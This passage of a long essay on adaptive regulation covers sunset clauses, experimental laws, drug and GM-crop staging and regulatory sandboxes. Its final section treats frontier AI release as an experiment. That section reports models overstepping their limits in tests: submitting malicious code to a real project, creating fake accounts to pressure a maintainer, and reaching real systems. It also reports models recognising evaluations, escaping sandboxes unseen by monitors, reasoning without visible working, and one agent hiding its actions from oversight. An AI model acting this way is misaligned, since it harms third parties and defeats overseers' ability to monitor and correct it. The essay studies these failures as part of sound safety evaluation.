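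A default can also end rules that nobody meant to lose. In 2022 the British government proposed that most of the EU law it had kept after Brexit should lapse at the end of 2023 unless ministers chose to keep it. In May 2023, while officials were still finding laws they had not known about, the government reversed the default so that all of these laws would continue except about 600 on a list.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that the legislature makes a sound decision about a rule with probability *a* and otherwise does nothing. Let *g* be the chance that the rule is worth keeping, *V* the loss if a good rule lapses, and *C* the loss if a bad one continues. Then

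expected loss if the rule lapses by default = (1 − *a*) × *g* × *V*

expected loss if it continues by default = (1 − *a*) × (1 − *g*) × *C*

If a rule is probably good (*g* = 0.7), both losses are 10, and the legislature acts 60 per cent of the time, a sunset has an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.7 × 10 = 2.8, compared with 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.2 for continuation. But the threat of expiry may make the legislature more likely to act. If it raises *a* to 0.9, the expected loss with a sunset falls to 0.7. In this example, the sunset is better as long as the legislature acts at least 83 per cent of the time when it faces the deadline. A legislature too busy or divided to meet its deadlines may let a useful rule expire.

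### How often sunsets end anything

The largest body of evidence comes from American states, which applied sunsets to whole agencies. Colorado began in 1976, and 35 other states followed within about five years. Common Cause, a campaign group that had promoted the idea, counted the results in *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982). The states had reviewed some 1,500 agencies. They abolished about one in five, modified a third, and re-created nearly half with little or no change.

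One in five is more than a sceptic might expect, although many of the abolished bodies were minor, such as small licensing boards. The figure also includes any that the states would have abolished anyway. The reviews took legislators a lot of time, and Richard Kearney found in *Sunset* (1990) that a dozen of the 36 states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws.

The modified agencies may matter more than the abolished ones. If legislators use the deadline to repair an agency they intend to keep, the sunset has succeeded even though the agency survives. A low termination rate is therefore weak evidence that sunsets fail.

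### Laws that are experiments

An experimental law is a temporary law that legislators pass to learn something. As Ranchordás describes it, such a law usually applies to a limited area or group, departs from the ordinary rules for a fixed period, and ends with an evaluation that informs the decision whether to extend it to everyone. France amended its constitution in 2003 to permit experimental laws, partly because treating citizens in different places differently would otherwise have been hard to reconcile with the principle of equality.

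A Dutch cannabis experiment is a careful example. Coffee shops in the Netherlands had long sold cannabis without prosecution, but nobody could legally supply them. Since April 2025, coffee shops in ten municipalities have had to buy only from licensed growers, for an initial period of four years. Researchers compare these municipalities with others that keep the old arrangement, whereas Uber's and Character.AI's trials had no comparison group.

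French ministers were less patient with an income supplement for low-paid workers, the *revenu de solidarité active*. They began testing it in selected *départements* in 2007, in a trial that could last up to three years. Parliament voted in December 2008 to extend the scheme to all of mainland France, five months before the evaluators delivered their final report, so the policy changed without the learning that the trial had been set up to provide.

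*Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (Ranchordás, 2021) criticises the poor design of many such schemes. If the authorities choose participants by unclear criteria and do not say beforehand what would count as success, the results cannot support a general law. The remedy is to write the questions, the comparison group and the evaluation date into the law itself, and to forbid extending the scheme to everyone before the evaluators report.

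### Objections to expiry dates

Critics say that temporary rules make the law uncertain. Ranchordás replies in *Sunset Clauses and Experimental Regulations* (2015) that an end date announced at the start can be easier to plan around than a permanent law that a new government may repeal without notice. The IRGC's *A short introduction to 'Planned Adaptive Regulation'* (2015) similarly defends scheduled reviews on the grounds that a rule nobody revises drifts out of date until a crisis forces an abrupt overhaul.

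The reply is only partly convincing, because people may know when a decision will be made but not what it will be. The American tax credit for wind power lapsed at the end of 1999, 2001 and 2003, and Congress later restored it each time. In the years after those lapses, new wind installations fell by 93, 73 and 77 per cent, according to industry figures. Legislators can reduce such damage by deciding on renewal at least a year before expiry and by protecting commitments made under the old rule. Congress partly did this in 2013 by letting wind projects qualify if construction began before the deadline.

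Another objection is that every renewal gives lobbyists an opportunity. The tax scholar Rebecca Kysar argues in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that expiring tax breaks suit politicians because the beneficiaries must keep coming back to ask for more. A common answer is to have an independent body publish its evaluation before the vote and to make decision-makers explain any departure from it, as the Clean Air Act does. But governments can capture a review as well as companies can. In 2012 American regulators set fuel-economy standards for cars up to 2025 and promised a review halfway through. The EPA confirmed the standards in January 2017, a week before President Obama left office, and withdrew that finding in April 2018 under President Trump. Such reversals would be harder to present as science if advisers served staggered terms and an administrator could dismiss them only for misconduct.

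The most familiar complaint about temporary rules is that legislators renew them routinely. The British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, and limited its powers to six months. Parliament then renewed or re-enacted those powers for more than 25 years before replacing them with a permanent law. A drafter can make renewal depend on a published evaluation, limit the number and length of extensions, and require a separate vote on each power. A determined majority can still pass a new law, but these conditions force it to act openly.

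### The EU's Digital Omnibus

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, duties for high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants or decide who gets credit, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, the date was August 2027. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first date, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). It moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

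The revision had a good practical reason. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies had fallen far behind in writing them. Several national governments had also not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the duties. Requiring companies to comply in August 2026 would have left many of them unsure how to do so.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, also publicly pressed for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman said there would be none, but in November the Commission proposed a delay, without the full impact assessment that normally accompanies major legislation.

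The two tests help to separate these influences. The Omnibus was not one of the evaluations scheduled in the AI Act, and the evidence behind it concerned whether companies and authorities were ready. Nobody had learned that the systems were less dangerous than legislators had thought in 2024, or that the duties did not work, since the duties had never applied. The Omnibus therefore changed the rules without new knowledge about risk. Decent evidence did support the change in timing, and the companies' campaign probably determined how quickly the Commission acted on that evidence.

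The Commission originally proposed to link the start of the duties to the standards. The duties would have applied some months after the Commission confirmed that the necessary support was available, with the later dates as a backstop. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. These are easier to plan for, but the duties will not start earlier if the standards are ready sooner, and legislators may face the same request if the standards are late again.

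The delay also postpones learning, because the high-risk duties require companies to keep logs, monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents. The 2024 Act called for a general evaluation report by August 2029. The evaluators will have 20 months of such records for most high-risk systems, instead of the three years they would have had under the old dates.

The Omnibus made the Act stricter in one respect by banning apps that create fake nude images of real people. The Commission's proposal had not included this ban, which legislators added in response to a harm that had already appeared in use.

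### Drafting the clause

A drafter first has to decide what triggers a review, because everything else depends on when the review begins. A review set for a fixed date is hard to overlook but may come before there is anything to learn. If the review instead follows an event, such as an accident or a measurement above a stated level, there is something to learn but it may be too late, so it is sensible to use both triggers. Judge and Petersen's *Planned Adaptive Regulation* describes how the Dutch flood-protection programme reviews its strategy every six years, while a group of research institutes watches between reviews for developments that should bring a decision forward.

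Morgan thought the evidence duty was often the weaker part of existing systems, including the air-quality programme. A clause that only requires officials to consider new evidence leaves them with whatever turns up. It should list the questions, name who must answer them and provide the money. The Dutch programme has a dedicated fund, averaging €1.25 billion a year until 2032, that pays for research as well as dykes. In 2006 the Institute of Medicine proposed that drug companies help pay for the studies behind a five-year review. The questions should also cover how people have reacted to the rule. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), which recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies, warns that companies may get round a rule or campaign against it. Farmers may also switch to another insecticide, which the EU's neonicotinoid review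 did not consider.

The reviewer should not be the body that wrote the rule. In all five of the American programmes, one group assesses the evidence and another decides what to do. Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent in 1975, after the cargo doors of some DC-10 airliners failed in flight and critics accused the aviation regulator of resisting the board's advice. The authorities have since carried out more than 80 per cent of the board's recommendations, though it cannot impose them. The dismissals at the clean-air committee show that the clause must also protect the reviewers' terms of office.

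A drafter can set the deadline by estimating how long the planned studies will take and adding time for the decision. Five years has been too short for soot rules in practice, and it would be far too long for frontier AI. A deadline also needs someone who can enforce it and will still want to after a change of government. If only campaigners can sue, that right is no use when they fear what the review will find, so the reviewer should be able to start and publish the review without waiting for the agency.

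Drafters choose the default last, since it matters only if the rest of the clause fails. A permission for a new technology can reasonably lapse, because the company that profits from it has the information and the motive to apply for renewal. A restriction on something that would cause lasting harm should continue until the review is complete, because the people it protects are often scattered and may not know it is about to expire. If a lapse would suddenly take away something people rely on, the clause can allow one short extension to finish a review that has already begun.

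## Expanding use only as evidence arrives

Regulators can also build revision into a permit, so that a company may use a new technology a little at first and then expand its use in steps, each permitted only after evidence from the last. This is called staged introduction, and it combines precaution with experimentation. Restriction is the default, so use stays at its current level if nobody reaches a decision, and each step is an experiment that informs the decision about the next. Medicines and genetically modified (GM) crops go through such stages, and some AI companies now give a new model to a few users before everyone else.

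The economic case for gradual adoption leaves open who decides when to expand use and on what evidence. A full staged system has five parts that settle this. A regulator might apply them to a new fertiliser as follows.

1. Contained test: researchers try the fertiliser in a greenhouse and measure what drains out of the soil.

2. Limited release: twenty farms use it for two seasons.

3. Comparison group: each farm keeps half its land on the old fertiliser, so that nobody mistakes the effects of a dry summer for those of the product.

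4. Stopping rule: before sowing, the regulator writes down which results will end the trial, such as a certain level of nitrate in nearby streams.

5. Approval to expand: the regulator examines the results and decides whether 200 farms may use the fertiliser. The manufacturer may not treat silence as a yes.

Van de Poel's conditions for a responsible experiment cover most of this, but they do not require fresh approval for each expansion.

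### Trial phases for medicines

Drug development comes closest to the full version. An American company must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its animal studies and a plan for the trial. The agency has 30 days to respond. If volunteers would face an unreasonable risk, it can delay or stop the trial with a "clinical hold". The trials grow over three phases, and a fourth phase follows after the drug goes on sale. The figures below come from the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research.

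| Phase | Participants | Length | What researchers look for | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | A tolerable dose and immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Signs that the drug works, and more side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Benefit to patients, and rarer or slower side effects | 25 to 30% |
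| 4 | Several thousand | After approval | Safety in wider use | |

Multiplying the percentages shows that only about 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. Companies abandon some of the rest for commercial reasons, but the phases clearly stop others. The phases also limit how many people get hurt, because a common and serious side effect will usually appear among a few dozen closely watched volunteers.

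### Selling cancer drugs before the final trial

Phase 3 can take longer than a patient with advanced cancer has to live. Since 1992 the FDA has therefore granted accelerated approval to some drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether the benefit exists. Thousands of people may take the drug before that trial produces the evidence that would normally justify expanding its use.

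Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2013 and 2017. (One drug can have several approved uses.) Confirmatory trials showed longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of the uses, or 43 per cent, and neither for 19. Trials for the other seven were still going on after a median follow-up of 6.3 years.

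The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, at least nine more than had shown a benefit of either kind. In a wider sample of 48 conversions, 21 relied on evidence that the drug delayed the cancer's growth, and one followed a negative trial. Delaying growth may matter to patients in itself. Survival figures can also understate a drug's effect on survival, because patients in the control group often switch to the drug when their cancer gets worse. But the FDA gives up much of its power over a company when it converts an approval. Edward Cliff, one of the researchers, explains in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) that the agency then finds it harder to get further trials finished on time or to withdraw the drug.

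Confirmation usually takes several years. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, examined all 166 cancer uses that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to full approval, after a median of 3.1 years. Another 30 had left the market, after a median of 3.8 years, and 34 were still unresolved. The medians leave out those 34, so they make the process look quicker than it is. One conversion reported in *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (2026) took 17.6 years.

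A long wait for regular approval is weak evidence that a drug does not extend survival. In the sample that Tibau and colleagues studied, drugs that extended survival reached regular approval in a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 years for the others.

Early access helped many patients, but most got little from it. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated that between 2012 and 2022 it added about 76,000 years of life among people on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for over-65s. Medicare spent about $263,000 for each year gained. Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68 per cent of the gain. More than half of the roughly 179,000 patients took drugs for uses with no demonstrated survival benefit, and 17 per cent took them for uses that companies later withdrew.

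*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable estimate. For most of the drugs studied, results in ordinary practice were better than with existing treatments. This estimate deserves less weight than the trials because doctors choose who gets which drug in ordinary practice, so the two groups of patients may differ from the start, and because most of the researchers work for Genentech, which sells cancer drugs.

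The obvious improvement is to start the confirmatory trial before approval. Tibau and colleagues found that conversion took a median of 2.8 years when the trial was already under way and 5.6 years when it was not. Part of that gap may reflect better drugs or better-organised companies. But starting early also makes recruitment easier, because patients who can get a drug from their own doctor have little incentive to join a trial that may give them a placebo.

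In December 2022, Congress authorized the FDA to require companies to start confirmatory trials early. In the draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), the agency says it generally intends to require this and may sometimes require companies to finish enrolling patients before approval.

### The EU's step-by-step rule for GM crops

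GM organisms need more caution than pills in one respect, because they can reproduce and cross borders by themselves. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) therefore includes a "step by step" principle. Under this principle, developers reduce containment and increase the scale of release gradually, and they may take each step only if evaluation of the earlier ones indicates that it is safe to continue.

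The directive requires two permits along this path. For a research release, a developer submits a risk assessment, a monitoring plan and an emergency plan to the national authority, which has 90 days to answer. Planting cannot begin without the authority's written consent. The developer must report any new information about risks immediately, and the authority can then change, suspend or end the trial.

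To sell the crop, the developer needs a second consent and must supply the results of the research releases. The preamble calls for field tests in the ecosystems that the crop could affect. The second consent lasts at most ten years. After sales begin, the developer must keep monitoring the crop's effects, including unforeseen ones, which few other rules address so directly.

Developers have rarely reached the last step. The only GM crop that EU farmers grow commercially is MON 810, an insect-resistant maize that regulators approved in 1998 under an earlier directive. Since 2015 national governments have also been able to refuse cultivation without showing that a crop is dangerous, and more than half have done so. A developer who expects a refusal at the end has little reason to pay for the trials, so a staged system can turn into a ban that produces no evidence.

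Regulators also need a way to let familiar products skip some stages. The directive allows shorter procedures for research releases once authorities have enough experience of a type of organism in a particular ecosystem. In June 2026 the EU went further for certain gene-edited plants. The European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* summarises the rules, which apply from July 2028. Plants whose genetic changes could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding will need only a verification, while plants with genes from unrelated species stay under the directive. The exemption depends on what breeders changed in the plant rather than on how it performed in earlier trials, which is quicker but assumes that similar changes carry similar risks.

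### The Farm Scale Evaluations

Britain added a large extra stage of testing. Around 2000, companies wanted to sell GM crops that tolerated powerful herbicides, so a farmer could spray a whole field and kill almost every plant except the crop. Conservationists feared that insects and birds would lose the weeds they fed on. The industry agreed not to grow the crops commercially until independent researchers had finished a set of trials called the Farm Scale Evaluations.

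The UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology's *Farm scale evaluations of herbicide tolerant genetically modified crops* says the study aimed to find out how the management of the crops affected farmland wildlife. The researchers used about 60 fields for each of four crops. They sowed part of each field with a GM variety and the rest with a conventional one, and counted weeds, weed seeds and invertebrates in both. Dividing each field made the comparison strong, because both parts had the same farmer and weather and much the same soil.

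| Crop | Weeds in the GM part | Insects in the GM part |
|---|---|---|
| Beet | Fewer | Fewer bees and butterflies |
| Spring oilseed rape | Fewer | Fewer butterflies |
| Maize | More | More bees and butterflies at some times of year |
| Winter oilseed rape | Similar in total, but fewer broad-leaved weeds and more grasses | Fewer bees and butterflies |

The herbicides explain these differences better than the inserted genes do. Walgate made this point in *Mixed results in GM crop trial* when the researchers published the first three sets of results in October 2003. The results for winter rape followed in March 2005.

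In March 2004 the government agreed in principle to GM maize, subject to conditions, but opposed GM beet and oilseed rape if farmers managed them as in the trials. Bayer withdrew the maize later that month, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. The trials had helped the government decide crop by crop, which a general argument about GM technology could hardly have done.

Critics attacked the maize result in particular. On about three-quarters of the maize fields, farmers had treated the conventional part with atrazine, a weedkiller that the EU was about to withdraw. The House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee objected that this made the comparison invalid. Joe Perry and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Nature* in 2004 and predicted that GM maize would still be better for weeds than conventional maize grown without atrazine, but by a smaller margin. The episode shows that during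 a slow trial, the conventional practice used for comparison may change before the results come in.

The trials also could not settle disputes about yields or food safety, which they did not examine. Half a field is too small to show effects on birds that feed across a whole district, and a few seasons are too short to show how weeds adapt. The researchers had not set out to answer these questions, but a minister has to consider them before approving a crop.

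### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets selected companies test a product under supervision, for a limited time and with some relief from the usual rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened an influential one for financial services in 2016. Companies typically tested on a small number of customers for up to six months. The regulator could give them a restricted licence, waive some of its own rules, or promise not to take enforcement action if they kept to the agreed plan.

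Most of the evidence on outcomes is about money. In a 2020 working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that companies raised about 15 per cent more capital after entering the British sandbox, and that their chance of raising capital at all rose by half. They also survived longer. The regulator reported in 2017 that about 90 per cent of the companies in its first group had continued towards a wider launch.

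None of these figures shows whether customers were better off or whether the regulator learned anything it could not have learned otherwise. A sandbox that let through every bad product could produce the same numbers, at least for a while. Better evidence would include customer complaints and losses, compared with those at similar companies outside the sandbox, and a list of products that the regulator refused to let expand.

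The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, where companies can develop and test systems before selling them, in some cases under real conditions. The authority running the sandbox decides how long each project can last. Small companies get priority and normally pay nothing. Authorities will not fine a company that follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith, but the company remains liable for any harm to other people, and the authority can suspend the tests.

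Most governments were slow to set up these sandboxes. In August 2025, only Spain had one in operation, according to a count by the European Parliament's research service cited in Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). Five other countries were working on theirs, four had said they intended to set one up, and sixteen had communicated no plans. The Spanish sandbox has hosted 12 high-risk systems. The original deadline for setting up a sandbox was 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved it to 2 August 2027. The Commission's AI Office will run an additional sandbox at EU level from 2028, according to the law firm CMS.

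Under the new dates, a government could open its sandbox as late as four months before the main high-risk duties apply in December 2027. That would leave companies little time to use it to prepare.

These sandboxes also don't require an official to decide that the results justify wider use. Participation is voluntary, and for most high-risk systems the company assesses its own compliance before sale. When the company leaves the sandbox, the authority writes a report that the company can use as evidence that it meets the rules. Such a sandbox is a supervised test, and it becomes a stage in expanding use only if someone makes wider use depend on the results.

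### Harms that a small trial cannot show

Even a well-run stage can end with a clean result for a harmful product. Suppose that a product seriously harms 1 user in 10,000 and that a company tries it on 1,000 people. Each person has a 0.9999 chance of escaping harm, so the chance that nobody is harmed is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

or about 90 per cent. Larger trials do better, but slowly.

| People in the trial | Chance of seeing no case |
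|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 3,000 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |

A phase 3 trial at the top of the FDA's size range would therefore miss the harm about three times in four. If a million people then used the product, about 100 would be harmed.

More stages would reduce that number. Suppose the company instead starts with 1,000 users, then adds 10,000, and then adds another 100,000. There is still a one in three chance that the first two groups produce no cases, but the third should produce about ten, and the regulator can stop the expansion there.

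This works only if somebody recognises the cases. A rare form of liver failure may stand out. But if the harm is a heart attack, and 1 user in 100 would have had one anyway, the third group will have about 1,010 heart attacks instead of 1,000. Nobody would notice the extra 10, because such a total often varies by 30 or more by chance.

Bigger trials also don't help when the harm depends on how many other people use the product. American farmers began growing soybeans that tolerate the herbicide glyphosate in 1996. Resistant weeds became a serious problem after farmers across whole regions had sprayed glyphosate year after year. A trial on sixty scattered fields could not have revealed this. A regulator who suspects a collective effect can concentrate the trial, for instance by letting every farm in one valley use the crop while another valley goes without. Such a trial would still miss effects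 that appear only in a national market or after many years.

### Harms that arrive late or escape

A harm may also appear only after the stage has ended. The FDA gave accelerated approval to the cancer drug Tazverik in 2020, when the known rate of new cancers among patients was 1.7 per cent. In 2026 the FDA announced that 18 of 318 patients who took it in a later trial, or 5.7 per cent, had developed new blood cancers, compared with none in the control group. Three of them died. Most of the 18 had been taking the drug for one to three years, and some fell ill after they had stopped. An independent committee recommended that all patients in the trial stop taking the drug, and the manufacturer, Ipsen, decided to withdraw it from the American market.

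The control group and the committee both worked as intended, but by then doctors had been prescribing the drug for about six years. Such late discoveries are common. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) found that 36 of 52 new cancer drugs led to a later safety action, usually an added warning, with a median delay of 2.2 years. Nine of the 36 then received accelerated approval for further uses. The study had no comparison group of drugs with ordinary approval, so its figures do not show how much of this a slower process would have prevented.

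The damage depends on how fast use grows before the harm appears. If the number of users doubles every six months and the harm takes three years to appear, 64 times as many people will be using the product when the first users fall ill. Each stage should therefore last long enough to reveal the slowest harm that the regulator hopes to catch. This is sometimes impractical. For diethylstilboestrol, an oestrogen that doctors gave to pregnant women, it would have meant waiting for their children to grow up. In such cases the regulator can expand use more slowly and keep following the first users after the next stage has begun.

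Staging gives the least protection when the technology spreads beyond the test area. In 2003 the company Scotts grew about 160 hectares of herbicide-tolerant creeping bentgrass, a golf-course grass, in central Oregon. Government scientists found that its pollen had fertilised plants up to 21 kilometres away. Scotts paid a $500,000 penalty in 2007. People later found the grass growing wild in eastern Oregon too, near trial fields in Idaho, and it has proved very hard to remove.

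An authority could end such a trial by withdrawing its consent, but the grass would keep spreading and might reach the land that was supposed to serve as the comparison. Before anyone grows an organism like this outdoors, researchers have to determine in the greenhouse whether it could spread, for example by showing that the plants are sterile.

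## Judging the release of frontier AI models as an experiment

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its release policy "iterative deployment". The company releases increasingly strong models, watches how people use each one, and applies what it learns to the next. This is close to what van de Poel means by a social experiment, so his sixteen conditions are a fair standard for judging it.

### The developers' case

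In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI explained why it releases its models. The company once expected AI to become generally capable at a single moment, so it treated early models with great caution and held back the full version of GPT-2 for most of 2019. It now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, and considers experience with each one the best preparation for the next. It also argues that release gives society time to adapt, because schools, employers and legislators can use modest models before powerful ones arrive. OpenAI accepts that it may have to limit some future systems to trusted users.

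The company also argues that some harms appear only in use, and its figures support this. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With about 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 1.2 million people. A trial with 1,000 users would probably have included one or two of them, too few for the company to learn how the chatbot should respond.

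Outside evaluators also treat release as a source of evidence. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and counted several weeks of public use without a major incident in the model's favour. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that the same model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. It found the company's evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion because evidence gathered after the release supported it.

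The argument about adaptation has some force. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warn that companies may start keeping their strongest models to themselves, and people cannot prepare for a model they have never seen. But adaptation takes time, and the companies decide how much time people get. Between mid-July and mid-November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. In the same period, the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems.

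### Tests before release

Van de Poel's first condition is that developers use other reasonable means of learning before they experiment on the public. Frontier developers run many tests and publish long reports on the results, and some let government testers try a model before its release. These tests are weaker, however, because models increasingly suspect they are being tested and because some tests have affected people outside them.

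A frontier model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. The model considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96 per cent of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

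Anthropic's own audit used tools that read a model's internal states. These readings suggested that Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 per cent for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects that the company offers almost no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is a good one, because awareness would not distort the results if the model behaved the same way regardless. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, it misbehaved somewhat more, so the ordinary results had been too favourable.

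Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026 AISI discovered that models had acted against real people during its hacking exercises. It had given Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

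Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers count such behaviour as important evidence of failure even if the model writes that it believes everything is simulated. That seems right, since a model that can dismiss real people as simulated in a test could do the same after release.

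Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar cases, in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real computer systems. The models had been told that they had no internet connection, but a mistake in the test's configuration had given them one. Van de Poel's first condition presupposes that a laboratory test is safer than a release, and testers of the most capable models now also have to establish that.

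Tests may also miss a sudden change. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biological risk, which concerns help with novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would reveal a large jump in ability before it happened.

### What monitoring can catch

Unlike the sunscreen makers, AI companies can keep records of what their product did and search them later. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four incidents. It had missed a batch of records, noticed the gap while preparing material for METR, and found the fourth. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Few other industries could check so much past use so quickly, although the search could find only the kind of incident that Anthropic was looking for.

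The evidence on current monitoring is less reassuring. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

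That kind of reassurance becomes outdated as models improve, and AISI's December findings suggest that monitoring is not improving with them. Companies commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. This depends on the model writing down what matters. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was for problems that would take about 6 minutes. These figures come from *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技.

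AISI also tested whether models could break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated computing environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. But the model refused to try in 64 per cent of its runs, so if refusals were equally common in every sandbox, about 16 per cent of all runs in the weakest one ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested an early version of the model with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful. However, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that some of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening faster than they had expected.

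Monitoring also has gaps. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports METR's estimate that only 75 to 94 per cent of the traffic from OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring. METR also found a way for an agent to hide hundreds of its recent actions. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

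Companies know much less about what happens to the people who use their models than about what the models do. They can count the users who mention suicide, but they cannot tell whether a conversation helped.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The next month the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for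 a delay.

METR's assessment at Anthropic between August and October shows how much the right to redact can matter. METR used internal records and staff interviews to study how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on hidden evidence, so readers know that evidence is missing but cannot check the reasoning.

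The difference between the public and private evidence mattered for judging whether Anthropic's models had crossed a safety threshold. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put the estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use that July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

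According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company had also changed its threshold for automated research since the previous report. A revision may make a limit clearer or stricter, but a company that sets the limit, measures the result and controls the evidence is as free to change the limit as NASA's managers were with the shuttle's O-rings.

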